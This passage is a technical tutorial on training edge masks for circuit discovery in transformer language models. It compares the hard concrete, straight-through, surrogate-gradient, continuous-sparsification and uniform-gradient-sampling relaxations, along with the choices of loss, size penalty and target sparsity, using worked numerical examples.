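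The five relaxations below instead use the slope $L'(z)$, which one backward pass computes for every edge. They differ mainly in the mask values at which they measure it. The choice of values matters a lot in the threshold example, where the slope is $-5$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and zero everywhere else, while the full difference $L(1) - L(0)$ is $-1$.

### Hard concrete: a random mask with exact zeros and ones

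Cao and colleagues, Conmy and colleagues, and Bhaskar and colleagues all use the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues introduced for pruning weights. It produces a random mask value in three steps:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \phi}{\beta}\right),\quad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

$$\bar s = \gamma + (\zeta-\gamma)\,s$$

$$z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar s)).$$

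The noise term $\log u - \log(1-u)$ is positive half the time. Adding $\phi$ makes the sum positive with probability $\sigma(\phi)$. Dividing by a small temperature $\beta$ moves the sum away from zero, so the sigmoid gives a number closer to 0 or 1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $s$ approaches 1 with probability $\sigma(\phi)$ and 0 otherwise.

At any workable temperature, though, $s$ never equals 0 or 1 exactly. Louizos and colleagues saw this drawback in the plain "concrete" distribution, which consists of the first step alone. They fixed it by stretching the range from $(0,1)$ to $(\gamma,\zeta)$, then clipping values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Edge Pruning stretches the range to $(-0.1, 1.1)$ and uses a temperature of 2/3. If $\phi = 0$ and $u = 0.7$, then $s$ is 0.781, which stretches to 0.837, and the edge is mostly open. If $u = 0.9$ instead, $s$ is 0.964, which stretches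 to 1.057 and is clipped to exactly 1.

The probability of a non-zero mask has a simple formula. The mask is above zero when $\bar s > 0$, which means $s > -\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$, or 1/12 with these settings. A sigmoid exceeds 1/12 when its input exceeds $\log(1/11)$. In general this cut-off is $\log(-\gamma/\zeta)$, so the condition on the noise is

$$\log\frac{u}{1-u} \;>\; \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} - \phi .$$

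For uniform $u$, the left side exceeds any number $t$ with probability $\sigma(-t)$. Therefore

$$P(z \neq 0) \;=\; \sigma\!\left(\phi - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right) \;=\; \sigma(\phi + 1.599),$$

since $\tfrac23\log 11 = 1.599$. The same steps with $s \geq 11/12$ give $P(z = 1) = \sigma(\phi - 1.599)$. The probabilities at two values of the logit are:

| Mask logit | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
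|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.168 | 0.664 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.188 | 0.802 |

The formula for $P(z \neq 0)$ is smooth in $\phi$, so summing it over all masks gives a sparsity penalty with a usable gradient and no sampling noise.

For the task loss, the backward pass treats $u$ as a fixed number. The mask is then an ordinary function of the logit, with derivative

$$\frac{dz}{d\phi} = \frac{\zeta-\gamma}{\beta}\,s(1-s) = 1.8\,s(1-s)$$

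if the value falls strictly between 0 and 1, and zero if clipping has set it to 0 or 1. So at a logit of 0, about a third of the draws tell the mask nothing about the task. At a logit of 3, 81% of them tell it nothing. Louizos and colleagues don't expect this to cause trouble, because networks with ReLUs have the same property and train well. The noise also keeps a confident mask from getting stuck, since some draws always land in the middle. In the threshold example, about 11% of draws at logit 0 fall between 0.4 and 0.6, where the gradient shows that the edge matters.

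Partial masks are also the method's main weakness. At logit 0, two-thirds of the draws blend the original signal with its replacement, which the finished circuit never does. After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use

$$\hat z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ \gamma + (\zeta-\gamma)\,\sigma(\phi))\big).$$

With the settings above, this is still a fraction for any logit between about $-2.4$ and 2.4. A fraction is acceptable when the goal is a smaller network, but a circuit must either include or exclude each edge. When Li and Janson trained hard concrete masks on edges, many logits were still around zero after 10,000 batches.

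Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, object to the randomness because it can change the network's output drastically from one pass to the next. They cite *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which reported that hard concrete gates could not make one type of image classifier sparse without reducing its accuracy to chance. This result is only a loose guide to circuit discovery, since that study trained the network's weights along with the gates.

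Anyone implementing the method from the Edge Pruning paper should check the formula. In the original, which *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* repeats, the temperature divides the sum of the noise and the logit. Bhaskar and colleagues print

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac1\beta\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \phi\right), \qquad \frac1\beta = \frac23,$$

where the factor applies only to the noise and makes it smaller instead of larger. Taken literally, this gives an exact zero at logit 0 with probability 0.027, and about 95% of the masks are partial. It may just be a slip in the write-up. They also draw $u$ from between $10^{-6}$ and $1-10^{-6}$, which keeps the logarithms finite.

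### Gumbel-sigmoid with a straight-through estimator

DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, avoids partial masks during training by rounding each random draw. It first computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\phi - \log\dfrac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{\tau}\right), \qquad U_1, U_2 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1),$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. This is called a Gumbel-sigmoid because, for uniform $U$, the quantity $-\log(-\log U)$ follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. The noise here is the difference between two such draws, and it has exactly the same distribution as $\log u - \log(1-u)$. So $s$ is the hard concrete sample before stretching, written in another way.

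Instead of stretching and clipping $s$, DiscoGP rounds it:

$$z = \big[\mathbb 1(s > 0.5) - s\big]_{\text{detach}} + s .$$

The "detach" operation makes the bracket a constant in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the two copies of $s$ cancel and leave the rounded value, which is 0 or 1. In the backward pass, only the last $s$ contributes, so $dz/d\phi = s(1-s)/\tau$. Researchers call this a straight-through estimator because the gradient passes through the rounding step as if it weren't there. With $\tau = 2/3$, a logit of 0 and the same noise as in the $u = 0.7$ example above, $s$ is again 0.781. This rounds to 1, so the edge is fully open in the forward pass, while the backward pass uses $dz/d\phi = 0.257$ to compute the logit's gradient.

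Every training run therefore uses a true circuit, in which each edge is present with probability $\sigma(\phi)$ regardless of the temperature. This seems to suit DiscoGP's aim of finding subgraphs that work on their own, since no component gets a half-strength signal.

The disadvantage is a biased gradient. As Louizos and colleagues point out, the backward pass ignores a step function that the forward pass used. The network computes $L'(z)$ at the rounded value, so the method only ever measures slopes at 0 and 1. At a low temperature, nearly all the gradient comes from draws close to the rounding threshold, and these are equally likely to round up or down. The average gradient is then approximately

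$$\sigma'(\phi)\cdot\frac{L'(0) + L'(1)}{2},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. The correct gradient has $L(1) - L(0)$ in place of the fraction.

The approximation is good when the loss curves gently. If $L(z) = (1-z)^2$, the slopes at the two ends are $-2$ and 0, and their average is $-1$, which is exactly the difference in loss between keeping and removing the edge. In the threshold example both slopes are zero, so the task loss provides no gradient and the sparsity penalty removes an edge that should stay. The problem is probably less severe in a real network, because the other masks are random too. They change the component's input, and in some runs they may bring it close to its threshold.

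### A step function with a surrogate gradient

Masks can also be trained without noise. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use a plain step function in the forward pass, so the mask at each training step defines a definite circuit. They trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero to make their circuits easier to read, then searched these models for the parts that do simple tasks. The masks apply to individual neurons, attention channels and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Removing a part sets it to its mean value over the training data.

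In the backward pass, the method replaces the zero derivative of the step function with the derivative of a sigmoid at temperature $T$:

$$\text{forward: } z = H(\phi), \qquad \text{backward: } \frac{dz}{d\phi} := \frac1T\,\sigma'\!\left(\frac{\phi}{T}\right).$$

The replacement is called a surrogate gradient. Gao and colleagues describe it as biased and compare it to the straight-through estimator. The surrogate gradient is largest for logits near zero, where a small change could flip the mask. Parts that are off still get gradients, which measure how the loss would respond if a little of the original signal returned. Training can therefore restore a removed part, which ACDC never does.

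They also clamp every logit to the range from $-1$ to 1 after each training step. They don't explain why, but the clamp may help keep the mask trainable by preventing the surrogate derivative from becoming too small. At $T = 1$, the value from which they start tuning, the derivative is 0.25 at the threshold and 0.197 at either limit. Without the clamp, a logit could reach 10, where the derivative is about 0.00005 and the mask would be almost impossible to change.

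Like the straight-through estimator, the surrogate evaluates the loss only at 0 and 1. Without noise, it evaluates the loss only at the mask's current value. In the threshold example, the loss has zero slope when an edge starts in the circuit, so the penalty pushes the edge's logit below the threshold. The slope is also zero there, so the edge stays out. A curved loss can instead keep the logit hovering around the threshold. With $L(z) = (1-z)^2$ and the same penalty of 0.5, the task loss has a slope of 0 when a part is kept, so the penalty pushes the part out. The slope is then $-2$, which outweighs the penalty and pushes the part back in. Whether the part ends up in the circuit depends on when training stops.

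Gao and colleagues choose the final number of parts after training, by searching for the size that exactly meets a target loss. They report that this size sometimes differs substantially from the size of the trained mask. They don't explain why, though masks hovering around the threshold could contribute. Even so, hard concrete masks gave them no better results on the same pruning task.

### Continuous sparsification: a sigmoid that sharpens during training

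Savarese and colleagues remove the noise in another way. Their method, continuous sparsification, starts with an ordinary sigmoid mask and gradually turns it into a step function:

$$z = \sigma(\kappa\phi), \qquad \kappa_t = \kappa_{\text{final}}^{\,t/N}.$$

Here $t$ is the current training step, $N$ the total number of steps and $\kappa$ the sharpness. The sharpness starts at 1 and grows exponentially to a final value, and a final value of 500 was enough in their experiments. A logit of 0.02 gives a mask of 0.505 at the start, 0.61 halfway through and 0.99995 at the end. With a logit of $-0.02$, the mask moves equally far towards zero. Unlike the straight-through and surrogate methods, this one computes the true gradient of the loss the network has just produced. They developed it to prune image classifiers, training the weights and masks together.

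The logit's gradient includes the factor $\kappa\,\sigma'(\kappa\phi)$, which nearly vanishes for most masks late in training. For a logit of 0.1, this factor is about 0.25 at the start and 1.95 halfway through, but falls to about $10^{-19}$ by the end. When the factor is this small, gradient descent can't adjust the mask even if changes elsewhere in the network make the edge important. Choices made while the masks are still soft therefore tend to become permanent. Savarese and colleagues reset $\kappa$ to 1 at the start of each round when they train in several rounds, so that they can remove more weights.

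The mathematical argument for the method is that, for any fixed non-zero logit, the mask approaches exactly 0 or 1 as the sharpness grows. But intermediate solutions remain possible, because at any finite sharpness some logit still produces any mask value between 0 and 1. The best achievable loss is therefore the same as for a plain sigmoid. In the threshold example, the mask can stay at 0.6 if the logit shrinks from 0.405 to 0.0008 as the sharpness grows. A training step of normal size would probably overshoot such a small target and push the mask towards 0 or 1, possibly the wrong one. Savarese and colleagues make the final mask strictly binary by applying a step function to the logits after training.

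They say the method gave better results in pruning than random masks did because it has no noise. It is unclear how far this, or the failure of hard concrete that they cite, applies to a network with frozen weights.

### Uniform gradient sampling: averaging the slope over the whole range

Li and Janson start from the difference $L(1) - L(0)$ and look for an unbiased way to estimate it. Suppose all edges except $k$ are either fully present or fully removed. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives

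$$L(1) - L(0) \;=\; \int_0^1 L'(z)\,dz \;=\; \mathbb E_{z\sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)}\big[L'(z)\big].$$

So if the mask value for edge $k$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the slope at that value equals, on average, the effect of removing the edge entirely. In the threshold example, a fifth of the draws land between 0.4 and 0.6, where the slope is $-5$, and the slope is zero for the rest. The average is $-1$, which matches the effect of removing the edge.

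The estimate is unbiased under these conditions:

- Only edge $k$ has a partial mask, and its value is uniform between 0 and 1.
- The other edges are on or off at random, according to their current probabilities.
- The loss changes without jumps as $z$ goes from 0 to 1.

Meeting the condition of a single partial edge would require a separate run for each edge. Uniform gradient sampling, or UGS, relaxes it and gives many edges partial masks in the same run. An edge with probability $\theta$ gets

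$$z = \begin{cases} \text{a uniform draw from } (0,1) & \text{with probability } w = \theta(1-\theta),\\ 1 & \text{with probability } \theta - w/2,\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-\theta-w/2. \end{cases}$$

Half the probability of a partial mask comes out of the probability of 0 and half out of the probability of 1, so the average mask value is still $\theta$. At a logit of 0, a quarter of the draws are partial, compared with two-thirds under hard concrete. At a logit of 3, 4.5% are partial, compared with 19% under hard concrete.

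The backward pass gives a slope for every edge, but UGS uses an edge's slope only from the runs in which that edge had a partial mask. It averages the slopes over those runs and multiplies the result by $\theta(1-\theta)$ to convert it into a gradient for the logit. Li and Janson use batches of 60 runs, in which each of 5 prompts appears 12 times with different random masks. An edge with $\theta = 0.5$ gets a partial mask in about 15 of the 60 runs. An edge with $\theta = 0.99$ gets one in fewer than one run per batch on average, and the task loss doesn't update its logit in batches where it gets none.

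They chose $w = \theta(1-\theta)$ to balance two kinds of error. More partial draws for an edge make its own estimate less noisy, but they disturb the estimates for the other edges. Noise also matters less for an edge whose probability is close to 0 or 1, because converting to a logit gradient shrinks the noise. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best $w$ is proportional to $\theta(1-\theta)$ times the standard deviation of that edge's gradient. Including the standard deviation didn't improve their results, so they left it out.

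The remaining bias comes from interference between partial edges. It would disappear if each edge's slope depended linearly on every other mask value, since the average values are correct. Real networks aren't linear in this way, and many edges are partial early in training. Every logit starts at 1, which makes $\theta = 0.73$ and $w = 0.197$, so about 6,400 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges have partial masks in a typical early run. Li and Janson assume that the interference is small but don't prove it. It should shrink as training goes on, because $w$ approaches zero when the probabilities approach 0 or 1. By the end, all but a few logits were strongly positive or strongly negative.

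Li and Janson also offer a new explanation of why hard concrete works. Louizos and colleagues presented it as a smooth version of counting non-zero masks. Li and Janson think it works because it samples slopes at partial mask values and so roughly approximates the integral above. The formulas support them. If the other masks stay fixed, the average hard concrete gradient for a logit is

$$\int_0^1 L'(z)\;\sigma'\!\left(\phi - \beta\log\frac{z-\gamma}{\zeta-z}\right)dz ,$$

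while the exact gradient has the constant weight $\sigma'(\phi)$ at every $z$. At a logit of 0, the hard concrete weights are fairly even, at 0.25 in the middle and 0.14 at the ends. At a logit of 3, they are 0.159 near $z = 1$ and 0.010 near $z = 0$. For an edge that training already favours, hard concrete therefore mostly measures the effect of weakening the signal slightly, which can be very different from the effect of removing it.

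Partial masks need extra care when a method also trains the replacement constants, as optimal ablation does. If the receiving component gets a blend of the original signal and the constant, training moves the constant towards whatever works best in the blend. Li and Janson therefore update a constant only through edges that are fully removed in that run.

### How the relaxations compare

In the table, bias is the difference between a method's average gradient and the exact gradient for a mask that is randomly on or off.

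| Relaxation | Noise | Source of bias | Gap between training and final mask | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | Random mask in every run | Weights slopes unevenly between 0 and 1 | Large: many masks are partial, and some logits stay near 0 | Louizos and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, Conmy and colleagues, Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Gumbel-sigmoid, straight-through | Random mask in every run | Measures slopes only at 0 and 1 | Moderate: masks are always 0 or 1, but undecided ones keep flipping | Yu and colleagues |
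| Step function, surrogate gradient | None | Measures the slope only at the mask's current value, 0 or 1 | None at first, but choosing a different size afterwards can create one | Gao and colleagues |
| Continuous sparsification | None | Measures the slope only at the current mask value | Large early on, usually small by the end | Savarese and colleagues, for image classifiers |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Random mask in every run | Interference when many edges are partial at once | Small: nearly all probabilities end close to 0 or 1 | Li and Janson |

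## Writing the objective

Every relaxation turns the slope of a loss into changes in the masks, so the circuit that training returns depends on what the loss measures. In most methods the loss has the form

$$\mathcal L \;=\; \mathcal L_{\text{preserve}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{size}} .$$

The first term compares the circuit's output with some standard, and the second penalizes the parts the circuit keeps. The weight $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. Without the second term, training could keep the whole model, and without the first, it could remove everything.

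### What the circuit has to preserve

Edge Pruning uses the KL divergence between the full model's distribution over the whole vocabulary and the circuit's. DiscoGP uses cross-entropy, $-\log p_{\mathcal C}(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the full model's top prediction. This loss depends only on the probability of that one answer, but it still trains the circuit to reproduce the model's mistakes. If $y^*$ were the correct answer from the dataset, the loss would instead favor circuits that correct those mistakes.

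Gao and colleagues built tasks that force a choice between two completions, such as closing a Python string with a single or a double quote. Cross-entropy on such a choice can ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

$$-\log\frac{p_{\mathcal C}(y^*)}{p_{\mathcal C}(y^*)+p_{\mathcal C}(y')},$$

where $y'$ is the wrong completion.

A margin loss also compares two candidates, but it drops to zero once the right one is far enough ahead. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, the revision of their node-pruning paper, add such a term to the KL divergence:

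$$\max\big(0,\ m - (a(y^*) - a(y'))\big),$$

where $a(y)$ is the circuit's raw score for a token and $m$ is the required lead.

These losses can rank the same circuits very differently. Suppose that on the mango prompt the full model gives "Juana" a probability of 0.50, "Kristi" 0.05, and words such as "the" the other 0.45. The table shows each loss for three invented circuits, with a margin of 2 and the other words kept in the same relative proportions.

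| | "Juana" | "Kristi" | Other words | KL | Cross-entropy | Two-way cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Circuit B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Circuit C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

Circuit A is easily the best by KL divergence. Circuit B has the best cross-entropy, better even than the full model's, because it gives the right answer a higher probability. Circuit C puts most of its probability on some other word, but it still gives "Juana" ten times the probability of "Kristi", so two-way cross-entropy doesn't distinguish it from the full model. The margin loss penalises only circuit A, even though A is the closest copy of the full model.

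The slopes explain why cross-entropy and KL divergence differ on circuit B. As the circuit's raw score for "Juana" rises, the KL divergence changes at the rate $p_{\mathcal C} - p_{\mathcal G}$, the difference between the circuit's probability for "Juana" and the model's. This rate is zero when the circuit's probability matches the model's 0.50. Cross-entropy changes at the rate $p_{\mathcal C} - 1$, which is still $-0.5$ at that point, so minimizing it keeps raising the circuit's probability toward 1.

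Yu and colleagues argue that KL divergence over the full vocabulary is the wrong standard, because a circuit for one task doesn't have to match the model on anything else, and the rest of the vocabulary dilutes the comparison on the task itself. A simple example supports them. If the full model gives "Juana" a probability of 0.10 and "Kristi" 0.05, a circuit that swaps the two prefers the wrong name, but its KL divergence is only 0.035.

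A loss that covers only the task lets the rest of the circuit's output drift from the model's. When Yu and colleagues compared only the candidate answers, DiscoGP's best IOI circuit had a KL divergence of 0.02 from the model. Haider and colleagues measured DiscoGP on IOI over the whole vocabulary and got 6.69, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. A divergence of 6.69 means the circuit typically gives the tokens the model predicts about 1/800 of the probability the model gives them. The DiscoGP circuit still had the larger gap between the two names' raw scores, at 8.75 compared with 3.62 for the Edge Pruning circuit. The loss is probably not the only cause of these differences, since the two methods also use different ablations.

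Cross-entropy seems good enough for showing that a set of parts can do a task. It is a worse guide to how the model does the task, because a model can contain parts that lower its confidence. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, Haider and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right name in an IOI prompt and reduce its score, perhaps to prevent overconfidence. Dropping these heads lowers a circuit's cross-entropy but raises its KL divergence from the full model. KL also gives more repeatable circuits.

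Combining KL with a margin loss keeps some focus on the task, but the two terms conflict if the margin is wider than the model's own gap. The KL term then pulls the gap back towards the model's value while the margin term widens it. This may partly explain why the revised IOI circuit of Haider and colleagues has a larger gap than Edge Pruning's (5.01) and a larger KL divergence (0.47).

### Requiring the rest of the model to fail

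A circuit can preserve the output perfectly and still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose two heads each copy "Juana" straight to the output and either one is enough. The size penalty removes one, and none of the losses in the previous section penalizes the removal.

DiscoGP adds a completeness loss for this reason. At each step it also runs the complement, which it gets by replacing every mask value $z$ with $1-z$, and compares the output with a uniform guess over the $K$ possible answers:

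$$\mathcal L_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1K\log p_{\bar{\mathcal C}}(y_k\mid x),$$

where $p_{\bar{\mathcal C}}$ is the complement's output distribution. With two names, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the complement gives each a probability of one half. If it gives one name 0.9 and the other 0.1, the loss is 1.20, regardless of which name is ahead. This makes sense, since a complement that reliably picks the wrong name still contains the information needed to tell the names apart. In the example of the two heads, the removed head ends up in the complement, which keeps answering "Juana". The completeness loss therefore pushes this head back into the circuit.

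The term doesn't catch every omission, though. In the OR network, both heads feed one MLP, and any working circuit needs the edge from that MLP to the output. The complement lacks this edge, so it fails whether or not the second head is in the circuit. More generally, if a circuit includes a bottleneck that every route passes through, the complement fails even if the circuit omits much of what comes before it.

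Yu and colleagues' results also show that a failing complement is weak evidence by itself. On IOI, where guessing gives 50%, the complement of DiscoGP's best circuit got 49.2% right. The complement of ACDC's circuit got 50.6%, even though ACDC has no completeness term. But ACDC's circuit alone, with everything else set to zero, got only 51.6%, so the circuit and its complement both failed. Removing 2.45% of the edges was enough to break the model, whether or not those edges could do the task by themselves.

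The completeness term looks more useful on a grammar task in which the model must choose between forms such as "themselves" and "herself". On this task, the complement's accuracy was 26% for the DiscoGP circuit and 54.6% for ACDC's. An accuracy below 50% is compatible with the aim of a uniform guess, because accuracy depends only on which form gets the higher probability. A complement that always gave the right form a probability of 0.49 and the wrong one 0.51 would have an accuracy of zero but almost the lowest possible loss.

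The completeness loss works against the size penalty, because moving more parts into the circuit weakens the complement. DiscoGP therefore has two weights to set, one for completeness and one for size. (Objectives can also include a penalty for overlap with an earlier circuit, to search for alternatives.)

### Charging for size

The most direct measure of circuit size is L0, the number of open masks. Methods with random masks penalize the expected value of L0, which is the sum of each mask's probability of being open.

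An L1 penalty charges for the mask values themselves. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, use one in a method that predicts a large model's circuit from a small model's. They learn a matrix that converts importance scores for the small model's components into mask logits $\phi_j$ for the $n$ components of the large one, and they train it to minimise

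$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma(\phi_j).$$

DiscoGP's size penalty has the same formula as that of Shao and colleagues, but $\sigma(\phi)$ has a different meaning. In DiscoGP, it is the probability that a switch is fully on. In the method of Shao and colleagues, it is how strongly a component's signal gets through, so training can lower the penalty by weakening a component without removing it.

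As a result, L1 shrinks masks that should stay at 1. Suppose a part has a task loss of $(1-z)^2$, which is 0 if the part is intact and 1 if it is gone, and the penalty is $0.5z$. Keeping the part costs 0.5 in total and removing it costs 1, so it belongs in the circuit at full strength. But the total loss has slope

$$-2(1-z) + 0.5,$$

which is zero at $z = 0.75$, where the total is only 0.44. Training weakens the part to three-quarters of its strength and stops there. In this example, the mask always ends up $\lambda/2$ below 1. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the shrinkage, but it also removes fewer of the parts that the task doesn't need.

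When the preservation loss is a KL divergence, its slope is zero with every mask at 1, so the L1 penalty at first lowers every mask, including those of essential parts.

Under zero ablation, the optimizer can also lower the L1 penalty without removing any edges. GPT-2's heads and MLPs rescale their inputs to a standard size before using them, so halving all the masks on a component's incoming edges halves the penalty on those edges but leaves the component's output essentially unchanged. This doesn't lower the L0 penalty, which counts a mask at 0.5 the same as a mask at 1. Shrinkage matters less for Shao and colleagues, who rank the components by score and test the top fraction, so only the order has to be right.

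The scale of the penalty also determines how heavily each kind of part is penalized relative to the others. DiscoGP averages the penalty separately over weights and edges and adds the two averages, so in GPT-2 small, removing one edge lowers the penalty as much as removing about 2,600 weights. Haider and colleagues scale the penalty to lie between 0 and 1 at each level of their hierarchy, because otherwise the tens of thousands of neurons would outweigh the 24 attention and MLP blocks. Gao and colleagues penalize the number of open nodes and start their tuning at 0.0001 per node, at which a thousand nodes add as much to the loss as 0.1 of cross-entropy.

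### Aiming at a target sparsity

Training can also adjust the price of size by itself until the circuit reaches a chosen sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues use the penalty

$$\mathcal L_s = \lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2,$$

where $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ is the target. They call it a Lagrangian term, after the standard method for optimising under a constraint.

Suppose the target is 0.9, the current sparsity is 0.8, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 5$. The penalty is $1\times0.1 + 5\times0.01 = 0.15$, and its slope in $s$ is

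$$-\lambda_1 - 2\lambda_2(t-s) = -1 - 1 = -2.$$

Removing another 1% of the edges lowers the penalty by about 0.02, so the removal is worthwhile if it raises the KL divergence by less than that.

Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the total loss, while gradient ascent adjusts the two multipliers to raise it. The penalty's slope is $t-s = 0.1$ in $\lambda_1$ and $(t-s)^2 = 0.01$ in $\lambda_2$. With a learning rate of 0.8, one plain step of gradient ascent would increase $\lambda_1$ to 1.08 and $\lambda_2$ to 5.008, though Bhaskar and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps. After the plain step, the slope in $s$ would be about $-2.08$, so the pressure to increase sparsity grows while the sparsity is below the target. If the sparsity overshoots, $t-s$ becomes negative and $\lambda_1$ starts to fall.

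With the squared term alone, the sparsity would stay permanently below its target. Suppose the KL divergence rises by 0.01 for each further 1% of edges removed, a slope of 1. With $\lambda_2 = 5$ and no linear term, the two slopes cancel when $t-s = 0.1$, so the sparsity stays 0.1 below the target. The linear term's slope is still nonzero when $s = t$, so with $\lambda_1 = 1$ the slopes cancel exactly at the target. Bhaskar and colleagues similarly explain that the linear term prevents a constant lag by encouraging the sparsity to overshoot the target.

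They also raise the target gradually. On GPT-2 small, $t$ increases linearly from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. With a final value of 1.1, the target requires removing about 14 more edges at each step. If $t$ were 1.1 from the start, the slope of the penalty with the multipliers above would be $-12$ while every edge was still open. The KL divergence has almost no slope at that point, so it would not keep the essential edges open. Raising $t$ slowly closes a few edges at a time, and the KL divergence can then show which of the remaining edges the task needs.

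A final value of 1.1 can't be reached, since a circuit can't lose more than 100% of its edges. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a target above 1 because runs usually converge slightly below $t$, and an unreachable target keeps pushing them towards higher sparsity. For CodeLlama-13B they set it to 1.2 and got circuits with 99.96% and 99.97% of the edges removed. But a target like this doesn't specify the size of the circuit. The gap between the target and the actual sparsity never closes, so the multipliers keep growing, and the final sparsity depends partly on when training stops.

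### Fixing the weight, the size or the loss

With a fixed penalty weight, the researcher chooses how much each part kept in the circuit adds to the loss, but doesn't directly choose the circuit's size. Researchers usually can't know the right weight in advance, so they train with several and compare the circuits. Haider and colleagues multiply the preservation terms by $1-\lambda$ and the size term by $\lambda$, choosing $\lambda$ between 0.7 and 0.95 from a few preliminary runs for each task and model. At 0.7, the size term counts 2.3 times as much as the preservation terms, and at 0.95 it counts 19 times as much.

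Even perfect optimisation can't find some circuits with any fixed weight on the sparsity penalty. Suppose the best circuits with 100, 200 and 300 edges have losses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the penalty per edge is below 0.002, the 300-edge circuit has the lowest total, and if it is above 0.002, the 100-edge circuit does, so no penalty selects the 200-edge circuit. A target sparsity can still select it, because the squared term penalises circuits with more or fewer edges than the target.

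Fixing a target sparsity roughly sets the circuit's size in advance, which makes it easy to compare methods by their loss at equal sparsity. But the right sparsity depends on the task. For one set of experiments, Bhaskar and colleagues chose 97.5% for IOI and 99% for Greater-Than. If the target is too high for a task, training still returns a circuit with about that sparsity, and only its loss shows that it is too small. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore sweep targets, much as others sweep the weight on a sparsity penalty, and plot the KL divergence at each sparsity.

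Gao and colleagues instead fix the loss and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. Their usual limit is a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right completion. This lets them compare circuit sizes between models. At any given loss, the circuits in their weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

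This rule still requires a penalty weight. Gao and colleagues train the masks with a fixed penalty per node and apply the loss limit only afterwards. They found the settings hard to get right, so for each combination of model and task they used an automatic tuner that ran 256 pruning jobs. The circuits were generally poor in the first rounds and much better by the end.

The limit of 0.15 is also the same however well the full model does. If the model's own loss on a task is 0.2, a circuit would have to beat the model to qualify. A limit relative to the model's loss avoids this. Haider and colleagues define the search problem as finding the smallest subgraph whose loss is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$ above the full model's, although they train with a fixed weight.

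### Penalties that are too weak, too strong or too sudden

If the penalty is too weak, the sparsity levels off early, and the KL divergence stays near zero because the circuit is still most of the model. Edge Pruning runs without node masks tended to stall in this way. For CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues also gave the node masks a separate Lagrangian term, with a target of 0.7, after preliminary runs on a smaller model reached higher sparsity that way.

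Too strong a penalty makes performance collapse, often suddenly. When Haider and colleagues swept $\lambda$, GPT-2's performance was stable up to 0.975 and Llama-3.2-1B's up to about 0.85, and both declined sharply beyond that. The threshold varied little between tasks for the same model. At these thresholds, the size term's weight was 39 times that of the preservation terms for GPT-2, but only about 6 times for Llama. A weight tuned on one model may therefore be too large for another.

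In the extreme case, everything switches off and training can't recover. Gao and colleagues saw this when they tried an L0 penalty on a model's weights during training, as an alternative way to make the model sparse. At high penalties, the model often deactivated all of its weights and stopped learning. They added a floor to the penalty, so that shrinking below a certain size didn't reduce it further.

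Circuit masks can get stuck for a similar reason. Suppose a route runs from a head to an MLP and then to the output, and both edges are removed under interchange ablation. Restoring only the first edge doesn't change the output, because the MLP's new value can't reach it. Restoring only the second doesn't either, because the MLP still computes its value for the corrupted prompt. The task loss therefore has zero gradient for both edges, so it can't bring the route back unless random masks happen to restore both edges, at least partly, in the same run.

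Bhaskar and colleagues ran into both kinds of failure on a small transformer that reverses lists. They had made it with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, so they knew the correct circuit in advance. The learning rate for the multipliers was hard to set, and the pressure easily ended up too weak or too strong. They solved this by raising the target more slowly, over the first 5,900 of 6,000 training steps, whereas another Tracr model had needed only 720 steps in total. The slower schedule let them use a higher learning rate for the multipliers and a target of 1.02, and the method then recovered the correct circuit exactly.

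## Running the training and rounding the mask

Once a researcher has chosen the masks, the replacement values, the relaxation and the loss, the search is a single short training run. Bhaskar and colleagues published most of the settings for Edge Pruning, and their search for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a good example to follow.

### Preparing the prompts and the model

Bhaskar and colleagues filled 30 sentence templates with names, places and objects to make 200 prompts for training, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing, and paired each prompt with a corrupted version. Earlier researchers had scored circuits on the same prompts they used to find them. Separate test prompts are safer because the search fits 32,491 edge masks to only 200 training prompts, so quirks in those prompts could cause it to keep some edges. The two prompts in a pair should have the same number of tokens,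 since the method replaces a removed signal with the one at the same position in the other prompt.

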